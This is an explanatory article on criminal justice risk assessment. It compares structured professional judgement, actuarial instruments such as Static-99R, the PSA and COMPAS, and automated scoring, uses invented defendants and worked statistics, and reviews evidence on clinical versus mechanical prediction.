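# Professional judgement and automated scoring in criminal justice risk assessment

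## What does a risk assessment predict, and where can a person stand in the process?

Risk assessment in criminal justice estimates how likely a person is to do a specified thing, most often commit another offence, so that officials can take the estimate into account when deciding how to treat that person. Judges use these estimates when they set bail and, in many places, when they pass sentence. Prison staff use them to choose a security level, parole boards to decide on release, and probation services to decide how closely to supervise someone. Police also use them, often after a report of domestic violence, to judge how much protection a victim needs. Nearly every US state and the federal system have adopted the practice in some form, according to *Risk Assessment*, an explainer from the criminal justice news site The Appeal. For decades the estimate was mainly an expert's opinion, but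 many agencies now produce it with a risk assessment instrument, a fixed set of factors and rules.

The outcome a risk assessment predicts depends on the decision it informs. At a bail hearing, the court wants to know whether the defendant will miss a court date or be charged with a new offence before trial. A parole board wants to know whether the person will commit new offences over several years. Other assessments predict only violence.

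### What counts as reoffending

Most instruments predict an official record of offending, such as an arrest, a conviction or a return to prison, rather than offending itself. The choice of record substantially affects the numbers. The National Academies' *The Limits of Recidivism* (2022) reports results from a US government study of people who left prison in 34 states in 2012. Police arrested 36.8% of them within one year and 70.8% within five. Over the same five years, courts convicted 54.4%, and 45.8% went back to prison. The conviction figure covers only 31 of the states and the prison figure 21, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Recidivism Patterns Explorer*, so differences in definition may not explain the whole gap between the rates. A return to prison need not involve a crime, since a failed drug test or a missed meeting can break the conditions of release.

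Many developers settle on rearrest within two years as the outcome to predict, because arrest records are plentiful and available sooner than conviction records. Researchers can also ask people about their own offending, which picks up crimes unknown to the police, but Das and Butts (2026) point out in *Recidivism* that people in trouble with the law may not answer accurately or honestly.

Rearrest is an imperfect measure of offending because police arrest some people who have done nothing, and because most crimes lead to no arrest. *Criminal Victimization, 2024* (Tapp and Coen, 2025) uses a national survey of victims to estimate that police learned of about 48% of violent victimisations and 30% of property victimisations. The FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026) reports that police cleared 47.4% of the violent crimes and 17.4% of the property crimes they knew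 about in 2025. The two sets of figures should not be multiplied, since the survey counts simple assault as violence and the FBI total does not, but either set alone shows that arrest records miss much crime.

The crimes missing from arrest records are spread unevenly across offences and places, which can distort how an instrument ranks people. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) examined violent incidents known to police in 16 US states. On average across the states, 73% of murders, 63% of aggravated assaults, 35% of robberies and 29% of rapes led to an arrest. For simple assault, the rate was 26% in Memphis and 54% in and around Nashville. An instrument that treats arrests as offences will therefore tend to underestimate the risk posed by sex offenders, and it will make the same conduct look riskier in one city than in another.

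Rearrest may overstate a racial group's offending for one kind of crime and understate it for another. Fogliato and colleagues cite ample evidence that minorities face a higher risk of arrest for offences that police go out looking for, such as drug and traffic crimes. In their own data on violence, though, police made an arrest in 36% of robberies by white offenders and 19% of those by Black offenders, while the rates for murder and rape were close. Much of the gap arose because agencies that dealt with larger shares of Black offenders made fewer arrests overall.

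Label bias is the error that arises when a formula predicts a proxy instead of the real outcome. More data can make it worse. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, show that a developer should drop a factor if, with the other factors held fixed, it correlates with the proxy in one direction and with the true outcome in the other. Their example is neighbourhood, because where police patrol affects who gets arrested. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) treats the score from one well-known instrument as unbiased for rearrest but biased for reoffending, and attributes the bias to the people who chose the proxy. The problem also affects testing, because an evaluator who compares people of different races with matching arrest histories is using arrests as a proxy for crimes. *The Progression of Disparities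 within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) discusses this difficulty.

Missed court dates are a similarly flawed measure of flight, which a judge may worry about. The Appeal notes that most people who miss court do so because they forgot, had no childcare or had nowhere to live, not because they were fleeing.

### One defendant, four steps

Adam Reed, an invented defendant, is 23. Police have arrested him for burglary, and a judge must decide whether he waits for trial at home or in jail. He has two earlier convictions, once missed a court date, and lost his job in the spring.

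The first step is to collect the facts. A pretrial officer may read Reed's file and interview him about work, drugs and housing; most instruments combine records with a questionnaire like this. Or software may pull his age, his convictions and the missed court date from databases, without an interview. Records are good on static factors (those that no treatment or effort can change, such as past convictions) but much poorer on dynamic factors, which can change, such as employment or drug use. An interviewer might also learn that Reed missed court because he was in hospital, while the database may record only that he missed it.

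The next step is to turn the facts into a risk level. An officer with no guide would weigh the facts and choose a level. In structured professional judgement, the officer rates each factor on a fixed list, for instance 0 if it is absent, 1 if possibly present and 2 if definitely present, but chooses the level by judgement rather than by adding up the ratings. One grave factor can be enough for "high". An actuarial instrument replaces that judgement with a fixed formula. Suppose the county's formula assigns 2 points for being under 25, 1 for each earlier conviction and 2 for a missed court date. Reed has 6 points, which the county labels "high". The total is the same whether the officer or a computer adds the points, so an actuarial instrument is not necessarily automated.

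Next, someone may change the level. A recorded departure from the instrument's result is called an override. Suppose a jailer reports that Reed has threatened a witness, which the formula doesn't take into account. Statistical instruments leave out rare events because they are rare, so some developers advise that a professional review the score, as Skeem and Monahan (2011) explain in *Current Directions in Violence Risk Assessment*. They also warn that clinicians may see "rare" factors too often. The makers of one violence instrument don't want overrides, and hold that the assessment is complete once the formula has produced its result.

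The last step is the decision, which is separate from the risk level. The judge might accept that Reed is high risk and still send him home with a curfew. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) separates prediction from decision because judges may also weigh considerations such as deterrence and retribution. Judges also have information that the formula lacks, including useful information, such as an expression of remorse, and noise, such as the defendant's manner in court. But a legislature or agency can take the judge out of this step by requiring that every "high" defendant stay in jail.

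Skeem and Monahan sort assessment methods by how many of four steps follow rules: choosing which factors to consider, measuring them, combining them, and reporting a final estimate. Unaided judgement has rules for none of these steps, a bare checklist for one, structured professional judgement for two, a formula whose result is open to review for three, and a formula whose result is final for all four. The arrangements below extend this scale from the estimate to the decision and also distinguish who does the work at each step.

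| Arrangement | Collecting the facts | Combining them | Changing the level | Deciding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided judgement | A person chooses what to look for | A person | No separate step | A person |
| Structured professional judgement | A person rates a fixed list of factors | A person, following a guide | No separate step: the level is already a judgement | A person |
| Hand-scored formula with override | A person fills in a fixed form | A formula | A person may, and records it | A person |
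| Automated scoring with a human decision | Software, from existing records | A formula, run by software | Depends on the agency | A person, who may depart from the score |
| Binding score | A person or software | A formula | Nobody, in the individual case | A rule tied to the score |

An assessment is a hybrid when a formula and a professional's judgement both shape the recorded risk level or the decision. Hybrids include hand-scored formulas that a professional can override and automated scores that a person considers when making a decision.

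The phrase "fully automated" causes a good deal of confusion because it has two meanings. It can mean that software produces the score without an interview or a human rater, while a judge still decides what happens to Reed. It can also mean that the score determines what happens to Reed. A county could have either without the other. For example, if a clerk adds up the points by hand and the law requires jail for everyone with 6 or more, the decision is automatic even though no computer is involved.

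### A thousand defendants

To see how good a score is, suppose the county scores 1,000 defendants, releases all of them, and counts how many of them the police arrest again before trial. The numbers are invented. The last three columns show the result if the county flags everyone in that row's band and every band above it.

| Risk band | Predicted chance of rearrest | People | Rearrested | Not rearrested | Total flagged | False positives | False negatives |
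|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 400 | 40 | 360 | 1,000 | 800 | 0 |
| Moderate | 20% | 300 | 60 | 240 | 600 | 440 | 40 |
| High | 30% | 200 | 60 | 140 | 300 | 200 | 100 |
| Very high | 40% | 100 | 40 | 60 | 100 | 60 | 160 |
| All | | 1,000 | 200 | 800 | | | |

The base rate is the share of the whole group with the outcome, here 200 in 1,000, or 20%. The threshold is the score at which the county starts to treat people as dangerous. If the threshold is set at "high", the county flags 300 people, including Reed. Of those, 100 are arrested again, and the other 200 are false positives. Another 100 people below the threshold are also arrested again, and they are false negatives. Although Reed is labelled "high", seven in ten people in his band have no new arrest.

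Plain accuracy, the share of correct predictions, is a poor guide. With the line at "high", the county's predictions are correct for 700 people in 1,000, but they would have been correct for 800 if it had flagged nobody. This problem gets worse as the outcome gets rarer. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi observe that if fewer than 5% of arrestees reoffend, a model that never predicts reoffending is right more than 95% of the time.

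Researchers therefore prefer a measure that does not depend on the threshold, the AUC (area under the curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen person with a new arrest has a higher score than a randomly chosen person without one, with a tie counting as half. The 200 people with a new arrest and the 800 without form 160,000 possible pairs. The person with the new arrest is in the higher band in 87,200 of them, and the two are in the same band in 39,600, so the AUC is (87,200 + 19,800) ÷ 160,000, or about 0.67. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. The invented county's AUC is fairly typical, since Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial instruments with AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73.

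The AUC measures only ranking. If the county had printed 20, 40, 60 and 80% beside the four bands, the order of the defendants and the AUC would be unchanged, but every prediction would be double the true rate. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and the rates that later occur, and it is perfect in the table by construction. Few validation studies report calibration, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi. That is a serious gap, since a judge who reads a risk level needs to know what probability it represents. The Appeal gives the example of the federal pretrial instrument, which sorts people into levels 1 to 5. Fewer than 20% of the people in level 5 face a new charge while on release, but a judge might think the level means near-certain trouble.

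These statistics don't determine where the county should draw the line. Moving it down from "very high" to "high" flags 60 more people who are later rearrested and 140 more who are not. Moving it down again, to "moderate", flags another 60 who are rearrested and another 240 who are not. Whether either move is worthwhile depends on how bad each error is and what the flag leads to. A false negative may mean a new victim. A false positive at the bail stage may mean that someone sits in jail, loses a job and becomes more likely to be convicted; at a parole hearing it may mean years more in prison. The move to "moderate" flags four people needlessly for each one it flags correctly, which is acceptable if the flag leads to a reminder call but not if it leads to jail. Whoever sets the line is making a value judgement, even when it looks like a technical setting. The county would also have trouble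 learning from its mistakes, because once it jails everyone above the line, it cannot observe which of them would have avoided a new arrest.

If the score is binding, whoever sets the threshold has in effect decided Reed's case before his arrest. Legislators sometimes set the threshold. When Skeem and Monahan wrote, Virginia's statute on sexually violent predators specified the instrument assessors had to use and the score a person had to reach before commitment proceedings could continue.

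## How do the tools work, from structured judgement to automatic scoring?

Risk assessment instruments differ in how much a person must do to produce a risk level. A clinician using the HCR-20, a guide to assessing violence risk, interviews the patient, reads their files and writes an explanation of their behaviour. The Public Safety Assessment, which many US courts use at bail hearings, needs only a few entries from official records. Other widely used instruments fall between the two, and most leave more to human judgement than their fixed scoring rules suggest.

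### The HCR-20

The HCR-20 (Historical Clinical Risk Management-20) is the best-known example of structured professional judgement. *Evaluation of a modified procedure for rating the presence of HCR-20 V3* (Minoudis, Singh and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 2,000 clinicians in which the tool's second version was the most common aid to violence risk assessment. The third version, released in 2013, has 20 factors in three parts. *Predicting violence in female forensic inpatients with substance use disorders* lists the parts and the period each one covers.

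| Part | Period | Factors |
|---|---|---|
| Historical | Whole life | Violence; other antisocial behaviour; relationships; employment; substance use; major mental disorder; personality disorder; traumatic experiences; violent attitudes; response to treatment or supervision |
| Clinical | Last six months | Insight; violent thoughts or intent; symptoms of major mental disorder; instability; response to treatment or supervision |
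| Risk management | Next six months | Professional services and plans; living situation; personal support; response to treatment or supervision; stress and coping |

*The empirical evidence base for the use of the HCR-20* (Challinor, Ogundalu and colleagues, 2021) sets out, in order, the seven steps of an assessment with version 3. Daniel Moss, an invented patient, stabbed a neighbour during a psychotic episode and now lives in a secure hospital. His psychologist has to advise whether he can leave for a day without an escort.

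In the first step she interviews Moss, watches how he behaves on the ward and reads his records. In the second step she rates whether each factor is present. The *Rating Sheet for Version 3 of the HCR-20* (Douglas, Hart and colleagues, 2013) lets her mark each factor "no", "possibly or partially" or "yes", or omit it if she has no reliable information. Moss gets a "yes" for violence, mental disorder and problems with employment. He gets a "partially" for poor insight, because he accepts that he was ill but doubts that he still needs medication. She may also add other factors that matter in his case.

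The third step, new in version 3, is to rate each factor's relevance as low, moderate or high. A factor is relevant if it helped to cause the person's violence or would make it harder to manage. Moss has rarely held a job, but he has never been violent over work or money, so employment has low relevance. His poor insight is only partly present but highly relevant, since he stabbed his neighbour weeks after he stopped taking his medication.

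She then writes a formulation, an explanation of how the factors combine to produce violence. She might write that Moss stops his medication when he lives alone and nobody checks on him, comes to believe that his neighbours are spying on him, and attacks to protect himself. In the fifth step she uses the formulation to imagine specific scenarios. In one, Moss moves into a flat alone and the same thing happens again. In another, he threatens a nurse who insists on an injection. For each scenario she considers how bad the harm would be, how soon it could happen and how likely it is. The sixth step is a plan to prevent those scenarios, such as supported housing and regular blood tests.

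Finally, she rates three risks as low, moderate or high: future violence, serious physical harm, and imminent violence. Moss might be moderate on the first, high on the second and low on the third. A single risk level would hide these differences, which matter a lot when the decision is about one day's leave.

The psychologist never adds up the ratings. According to the version 2 manual, as quoted by Challinor and colleagues, "it makes little sense to sum the numbers of risk factors" for clinical purposes and then apply fixed cut-offs. A sum would give Moss's employment history more weight than his poor insight, even though only his poor insight helps to explain the stabbing.

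The HCR-20 manual advises clinicians not to add up the ratings, but researchers usually do. Challinor and colleagues searched for studies up to June 2018 and found 191 that used version 2, of which 176 (92%) relied on summed scores. Of the 21 studies that used version 3, 18 examined the presence ratings and none examined the scenarios or the management plans. Only one study tested whether using the HCR-20 changed the rate of violence. Most of the research therefore supports the HCR-20 as a points scale, and there is little direct evidence for the full method.

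Agencies sometimes also turn part of the guide into a formula. In the Australian state of Victoria, prison service clinicians score the ten historical items from a woman's file and add up the points. Women who score 8 or more out of 20 go on to a full assessment, according to *Discriminative and predictive validity of risk assessment measures for women incarcerated*. The same factors can serve first as an actuarial screen and then as a guide to judgement.

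The clinical and risk management ratings can change as a patient improves, which is a large part of the method's appeal. Minoudis and colleagues describe three studies in which later violence rose and fell with these ratings. They suspected that the usual three-point scale would miss small changes, so they had clinicians rate 225 men on both that scale and a seven-point one. Their team included two of the people who wrote version 3. The two scales had about the same predictive accuracy. The study did not follow changes over time, so it is still unclear whether the seven-point scale tracks them better.

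### Static-99R

Static-99R is an actuarial instrument that estimates the chance that a man who has committed a sex offence will be charged with or convicted of another. Karl Hanson and David Thornton created the original Static-99 by merging two shorter lists, and the revised version dates from 2009. An assessor doesn't need to interview the man. The Public Safety Risk Assessment Clearinghouse's *Static-99R*, a profile for practitioners, gives a completion time of 10 to 60 minutes, depending on how well organised the file is.

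The instrument has ten items, and *Static-99R Coding Rules* (Phenix, Fernandez and colleagues, 2017) explains in about 40 pages how to score them. Peter Hale, the fictional man in the table, is about to leave prison, where he was sent for assaulting a woman he knew from work.

| Item | Points | Hale | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age at release | 1 if 18 to 34; 0 if 35 to 39; −1 if 40 to 59; −3 if 60 or older | 36 | 0 |
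| Lived with a partner for two years | 1 if never | Never | 1 |
| Conviction for non-sexual violence alongside the current sex offence | 1 | No | 0 |
| Earlier conviction for non-sexual violence | 1 | Yes | 1 |
| Earlier sex offences | 0 to 3, by number of charges or convictions | One | 1 |
| Four or more earlier sentencing dates | 1 | No, two | 0 |
| Any conviction for a sex offence without contact | 1 | No | 0 |
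| Any victim unrelated to him | 1 | Yes | 1 |
| Any victim who was a stranger | 1 | No | 0 |
| Any male victim | 1 | No | 0 |
| Total | | | 4 |

A score of 4 puts Hale in level IVa, "above average risk". To turn the score into a probability, the assessor needs a separate table of reoffending rates among earlier groups of men. Helmus, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Static-99R & Static-2002R Evaluators' Workbook*, estimate that 9.2% of men with a score of 4 in ordinary prison and probation samples are charged with or convicted of a new sex offence within five years, and 17.2% within twenty. The workbook's second table, for groups with high risk and high needs, gives a five-year figure of 17.3% for the same score. Hale's ten answers don't determine which group he belongs to, so the choice of table can nearly double his estimated five-year risk.

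Scoring leaves some room for judgement. An assessor must have an official criminal record for the five items on past offences. For the three items on victims, she may accept what the man tells her if it is more likely than not to be true. But once she has scored the items, she may not adjust the result. Phenix and colleagues tell assessors to follow the rules even when doing so "feels silly", because the published reoffending rates apply only to scores produced in the same way. They also warn that overrides substantially reduce the instrument's predictive accuracy. If Hale threatens a former victim, the assessor should report the threat beside the score and leave the score at 4.

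Treatment does not change Hale's score either, but time can change what the score means. Helmus and colleagues advise assessors to lower the estimated risk for each year that a man lives in the community without a new sex offence. A conviction for something else, such as theft, sets him back by 3.3 years. Age at release also affects the score, so Hale would score 3, in the "average" level, if he left prison at 40.

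Assessors make mistakes even with this short list. Audits of completed forms most often find arithmetic errors, and Phenix and colleagues recommend adding the points twice or using a spreadsheet. Their own tally sheet reverses the item on partners, giving a point to men who have lived with a partner, which contradicts their written rules. The separate *Static-99R Coding Form* has it right. Care also seems to matter. Phenix and colleagues report that scores from supervision officers who had completed every form in a study predicted new sex offences with an AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.68 for officers who had sent in incomplete sets. The more careful officers may have differed in other ways, but the gap suggests that results still depend on the assessor even when the formula is fixed.

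### The LSI-R and the LS/CMI

Static-99R does not help a probation officer decide what to work on with someone, because almost nothing in it can change. The Level of Service Inventory-Revised (LSI-R), a 54-item instrument from the 1990s, covers both risk and needs. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe it as one of the most widely used instruments in the world for sentencing and probation. Its successor, the Level of Service/Case Management Inventory (LS/CMI), has 43 items in its main risk section, covering eight areas: criminal history, education and employment, family, leisure, companions, alcohol and drugs, attitudes that favour crime, and a pattern of antisocial behaviour.

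Suppose Adam Reed, the burglary defendant from the previous section, pleads guilty and gets probation. His officer interviews him and checks his answers against the file. Each item that applies to him, such as a past conviction, unemployment or friends with criminal records, adds one point. Some items need a rating first. For example, the officer rates his use of free time from 0 to 3, depending on how satisfactory it is, then converts the rating into one point or none.

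The total places Reed in one of five bands: very low (0 to 4), low (5 to 10), medium (11 to 19), high (20 to 29) or very high (30 and above). With 19 points he is medium risk, but if the officer decides that his drinking has also caused trouble in his family, he has 20 and is high risk. Two officers who listened to the same interview could therefore place him in different bands while both following the formula.

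The LS/CMI also lets an officer openly override the risk level that the score gives. She might raise Reed's level because of the reported threat to a witness, or lower it because an illness has left him unable to get about. The form records the score, the final level and her reason, so a supervisor or researcher can compare them later.

Every item in the main section has equal weight. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain that the designers of such instruments chose the form of the calculation based on theory and earlier research, rather than having a computer learn it from data. Equal weights make the total easy to work out by hand and explain to Reed, but they also allow an unsatisfying hobby to add as much to his total as a past conviction.

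The rest of the LS/CMI covers what happens after scoring. The officer records Reed's particular needs, writes a supervision plan to address them and notes his progress. If he finds a job and stops drinking, his score falls at the next assessment.

### The Public Safety Assessment

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is an actuarial instrument that the Laura and John Arnold Foundation, a US philanthropy, developed to inform decisions about release before trial. It has nine factors and produces three results: scores from 1 to 6 for missing court and for a new arrest, and a flag for a new arrest for violence. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) lists all the points. This openness is unusual and makes the PSA a good instrument to work through in full. Some factors combine others, so the table has eleven rows.

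| Factor | Missing court | New arrest | New violent arrest | Reed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age at arrest | – | 2 if 22 or younger | – | 23 |
| Current offence is violent | – | – | 2 | No |
| Current offence is violent, and aged 20 or younger | – | – | 1 | No |
| Another charge pending at the time of arrest | 1 | 3 | 1 | No |
| Earlier misdemeanour conviction | – | 1 | – | Yes |
| Earlier felony conviction | – | 1 | – | Yes |
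| Earlier conviction of either kind | 1 | – | 1 | Yes |
| Earlier violent convictions | – | 1 for one or two; 2 for three or more | 1 for one or two; 2 for three or more | None |
| Missed court in the past two years | 2 for once; 4 for twice or more | 1 for once; 2 for twice or more | – | Once |
| Missed court more than two years ago | 1 | – | – | No |
| Earlier sentence to jail or prison | – | 2 | – | No |

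Only four of the rows count towards Reed's score for missing court. He has no other charge pending, which gives 0 points. He has an earlier conviction, which gives 1. He missed one court date fourteen months ago, which gives 2, and none before that, which gives 0. His total is 3.

A conversion table then turns the total into the final score. A total of 0 becomes 1, 1 becomes 2, 2 becomes 3, 3 or 4 becomes 4, 5 or 6 becomes 5, and 7 becomes 6. Reed's failure-to-appear score is therefore 4 out of 6. If he had missed the hearing eleven months earlier, just outside the two-year limit, he would have 1 point for it instead of 2, and his final score would be 3.

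From the same facts, he gets 3 points toward his new-arrest score, one for each kind of conviction and one for the missed hearing. Those points convert to a score of 3. If he were 22, he would have 5 points and a score of 4. He has 1 point for violence, and the flag requires 4.

Reed lost his job in the spring, but this does not affect any of these results because the PSA has no factor for employment. His account of why he missed court has no effect either, because the *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022) limits staff to administrative records and forbids them to use anything the defendant reports about himself. Its definition of a missed hearing makes exceptions if the defendant was in jail that day or if the court withdrew the warrant the same day it issued it, but not if he was in hospital. Reed's lawyer can still tell the judge about the hospital, but only as a reason to depart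 from what the score suggests.

According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the developers appear to have derived the weights by logistic regression, which estimates how much each factor multiplies the odds of an outcome when the other factors stay the same. The developers then rounded the results to whole numbers to make scoring easier. Sources differ on the number of cases in the data. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016) gives 1.5 million from about 300 jurisdictions, whereas Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, which now supports the courts that use the instrument, gives about 750,000 from roughly the same number of jurisdictions.

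Anyone could add up Reed's points on paper, but Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Responsible Use of the Public Safety Assessment* (2022) prohibits courts from calculating scores by hand and requires them to use an automated system, to avoid human error. Courts also may not change the factors or the points.

Even when the calculation is automated, people may still have to work out what the records mean. The scoring manual has pages of advice on this. For example, if a person's birth date makes him 21 in the jail's database and 31 in the state's, and he has adult arrests going back ten years, staff should conclude that he is 31. If they can't tell whether a conviction from another state was for a violent crime, they should leave it out of the violent convictions and look into it further.

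Local definitions also affect the score. Some places treat a case as finished when the defendant pleads guilty, others only at sentencing. If police again arrest someone who has pleaded guilty to a non-violent offence and is awaiting sentence, the first kind of place counts the earlier case as a conviction, which adds at most 1 point to his total for a new arrest. The second kind counts it as a pending charge, which adds 3.

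The judge decides whether Reed goes home and can weigh the scores along with other information. *How the PSA Works*, from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, explains that each area writes its own matrix, a policy that links scores to conditions of release such as reminders or check-ins. The organisation advises that the matrix should never include detention or money bail.

### COMPAS

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial product from Equivant, formerly Northpointe. Courts, prisons and probation services in the United States use it, and it has become the usual example in arguments about algorithms in justice. Its software computes scores from official records and a questionnaire. One version of the questionnaire that became public has 137 questions about arrests and convictions as well as the person's friends, family, schooling, housing,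 drug use and attitudes.

Most of those answers feed into scales that describe a person's needs, such as help with drug use or housing, rather than into the main risk scores. The company has named the main inputs to the score that predicts violent reoffending: current age, age at first arrest, past violence, past failures to comply with the terms of release, and problems with education and work. It keeps the exact weights secret. The result is a number from 1 to 10 that ranks the person against a comparison group, so an 8 does not mean an 80% chance of reoffending.

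A defendant can therefore check whether his answers and record are correct, but he can't recompute his score as Reed could with the PSA. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that researchers who tried to reconstruct the calculation found something close to a simple weighted sum. If that is right, the formula is hard to examine because it is a trade secret, and publishing a page of weights would largely solve the problem.

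### Random forests

Most risk assessment instruments in use are older and simpler than the term "artificial intelligence" implies, although people often apply that term to COMPAS. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the instruments mostly use classical statistics, and that machine learning, in which a computer searches through many possible formulas for the one that predicts best, is rare. They found only one working example, a model that the Pennsylvania parole board used. There is at least one other, built for Philadelphia's probation department. Both are random forests.

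A random forest consists of hundreds of decision trees, each of which sorts people by a series of splits. The first split might separate people under 25 from everyone else. The next might divide the younger group by whether they have more than three arrests, and the older group by time since the last offence. Each path ends in a predicted outcome. The Philadelphia model predicted whether people starting probation would commit a serious new offence, a less serious one, or none within two years, and the department used the prediction to decide how closely to supervise them. The Pennsylvania model gave the parole board a similar forecast that distinguished violent from non-violent crime, and the board still made the decision.

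To build a tree, a developer starts with old cases whose outcomes are known. The program draws a random sample of them and finds the split that best separates people with different outcomes. It then splits each resulting group the same way, and so on. At each split, it can use only a few factors, chosen at random. The program repeats the process with a new sample each time, so the trees all differ. A single tree tends to fit chance patterns in its own sample, but when many different trees vote, their errors partly cancel out.

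Suppose a random forest of 500 decision trees is used to assess Reed. In this invented example, 210 trees predict a violent offence, 160 a non-violent offence and 130 no offence. The forest forecasts a violent offence because that outcome has the most votes, even though 58% of the trees predicted something else.

The developer can also make some errors count for more than others. If the agency considers it much worse to miss a future violent offender than to give a false alarm, the developer can add extra violent cases to each sample. More trees will then vote for "violent", and more people who would never have been violent will get that label. This is the same value judgement as setting the threshold on a points scale, but here the developer makes it before anyone sees a score. Because the extra cases change how the trees vote, the 210 votes should not be read as a 42% chance of violence.

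Trees can capture combinations of factors that a points scale misses. On most points scales, a missed court date adds the same amount for a man of 20 as for a man of 50, but in a forest it can affect the prediction a lot for one and hardly at all for the other. The PSA's developers added one such combination, an extra point for a violent offence by someone aged 20 or younger, whereas a forest finds combinations without anyone proposing them.

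However, no one can recompute or explain the forecast in a few lines. Publishing all 500 trees would not give Reed a reason he could dispute, so this problem differs from the secrecy around COMPAS. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggest that this opacity may have held back the use of machine learning. They also say the evidence is mixed on whether it predicts crime better than older methods. The type of data may explain this. Machine learning gains most on material such as images, sound and text, where complicated patterns are common, whereas a criminal justice agency usually has a short list of facts such as age, past offences and employment.

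### Do the generations lead to automation?

Researchers often divide the history of risk assessment into generations. James Bonta proposed the first three in 1996, and *Automated Offender Risk Assessment* (Wormith, 2017) summarises them. The first was unaided clinical judgement. The second used actuarial instruments made up of static factors. The third added dynamic factors, or needs, so that staff could also use the assessment to decide what to work on. In 2006 Don Andrews, Bonta and Wormith added a fourth, which ties the assessment to a plan for treatment and supervision. The LSI-R belongs to the third generation and the LS/CMI to the fourth.

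Of the three moves between the first four generations, only the first, from judgement to formula, brought assessment closer to automation. Second-generation instruments needed only a file. The third generation added lengthy interviews and gave officers more to rate, and the fourth also required them to plan and follow up. Each of these later changes made assessment harder to automate, so automated scoring does not continue a steady trend as a fifth step.

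The dates don't line up with the generations either. Static-99R came out in 2009 and the PSA in the following decade, both after the LSI-R, but they consist almost entirely of facts that no treatment can change, which makes them second-generation instruments by content. The HCR-20 has no clear place because it covers needs and leads to a plan, as the later generations do, but assessors set the risk level by judgement. Bonta's scheme sorts instruments mainly by what they measure, but the Pennsylvania and Philadelphia forests differ from the rest in how they calculate.

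Wormith concedes that the scheme may look simplistic, because it ignores many variations within and across the generations. Its inventors also had a stake in it, because it places their own instruments at the top. Andrews and Bonta created the LSI-R, and Wormith discloses that he receives royalties from the LS/CMI. Their stake doesn't make the scheme wrong, and Wormith cites a 1996 meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones, in which needs predicted reoffending at least as well as static factors, although needs were harder to score.

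An agency that replaces an LS/CMI interview with an automated score from criminal records is therefore usually returning to an older kind of content, even though the technology is newer. It gets a result faster but loses the part of the assessment that shows an officer what might help. This loss is not inevitable, because software can also use records of drug tests, courses and jobs where an agency keeps them. Wormith's essay, subtitled "The Next Generation or a Black Hole?", discusses one attempt to automate scoring, Minnesota's MnSTARR 2.0.

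## Does a formula predict reoffending better than a professional?

How an agency's predictions change, if at all, when it scores people's records instead of interviewing them depends largely on how well its professionals predicted in the first place. Psychologists have argued about how well professionals predict since 1954, when Paul Meehl of the University of Minnesota published a book comparing clinical with statistical prediction. Meehl had found about 20 studies in which professionals and formulas predicted the same outcomes, and in all but one the formula did about as well or better. Grove and Meehl later drew on 136 studies in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, and again found that the formula was almost always as good or better.

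The studies test how best to combine data about a person, not how best to collect it. Both methods start with data such as test results, life history and an interviewer's ratings. In the clinical method, someone considers the data, perhaps with colleagues, and reaches a conclusion. In the mechanical method, a formula combines the data. Interviews can still be useful even if the formula predicts better, because an interviewer's ratings can go into the formula, as they do with the LSI-R.

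*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled the results of 136 studies on many kinds of human health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than professionals on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, and professionals in 6% to 16%. In roughly half the studies, neither had a substantial advantage.

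More experienced professionals did no better against the formula than less experienced ones. Professionals did worse relative to the formula when the data included an interview, where one might expect human judgement to be most useful. Perhaps people give too much weight to what they have just heard in a vivid conversation.

Most of this research was not about crime. Palo Alto University's *What Do Recent Meta-Analyses Reveal About the Comparison of Structured Professional Judgment*, a summary for forensic psychologists, describes Ægisdóttir and colleagues' 2006 meta-analysis of 67 studies. The meta-analysis found that formulas had a 13% advantage over professionals overall and a 17% advantage for violent or criminal behaviour. Some researchers concluded that formulas should replace clinical assessment altogether.

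The older evidence was too weak to support that conclusion. In 2021 Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues examined the existing systematic reviews and found that none had directly compared risk assessment tools with unaided judgement. Two thirds of the underlying studies dated from the 1980s or earlier, and 89% had serious flaws in their methods. Many treated a legal or administrative decision as a professional's prediction, which is unreliable because a parole board may refuse to release someone it considers safe.

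A later meta-analysis, *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues, 2025), fills much of this gap. It pooled 31 studies, covering 45,673 risk judgements, that directly compared risk assessment instruments with unaided judgement. Total scores on the instruments predicted violent, sexual and general offending significantly better than unaided judgement did. This advantage held across populations and settings, and after the researchers accounted for flaws in the studies.

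### Structured judgement against formulas

The poor record of unaided judgement doesn't show that a psychologist who uses the HCR-20 would do better with a formula, because the guide already structures her judgement.

On average, a formula probably does not predict reoffending better than a professional using structured judgement. Palo Alto University describes three meta-analyses on this question. Guy (2008) drew on 113 studies and found that structured professional judgement predicted about as well as actuarial instruments, particularly when researchers tested the assessors' final ratings instead of adding up the items. This matters because most research on the HCR-20 uses the sums. If the final ratings predict at least as well as the sums, the assessor's final judgement does not reduce accuracy.

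Singh, Grann and Fazel (2011) covered nine instruments and 25,980 people, and again the two approaches performed similarly. Instruments made for a particular population and outcome did better than general ones. Fazel, Singh and colleagues (2012) analysed 73 samples and found no significant difference between the two approaches. These two analyses share several authors and probably many of the same studies, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmations.

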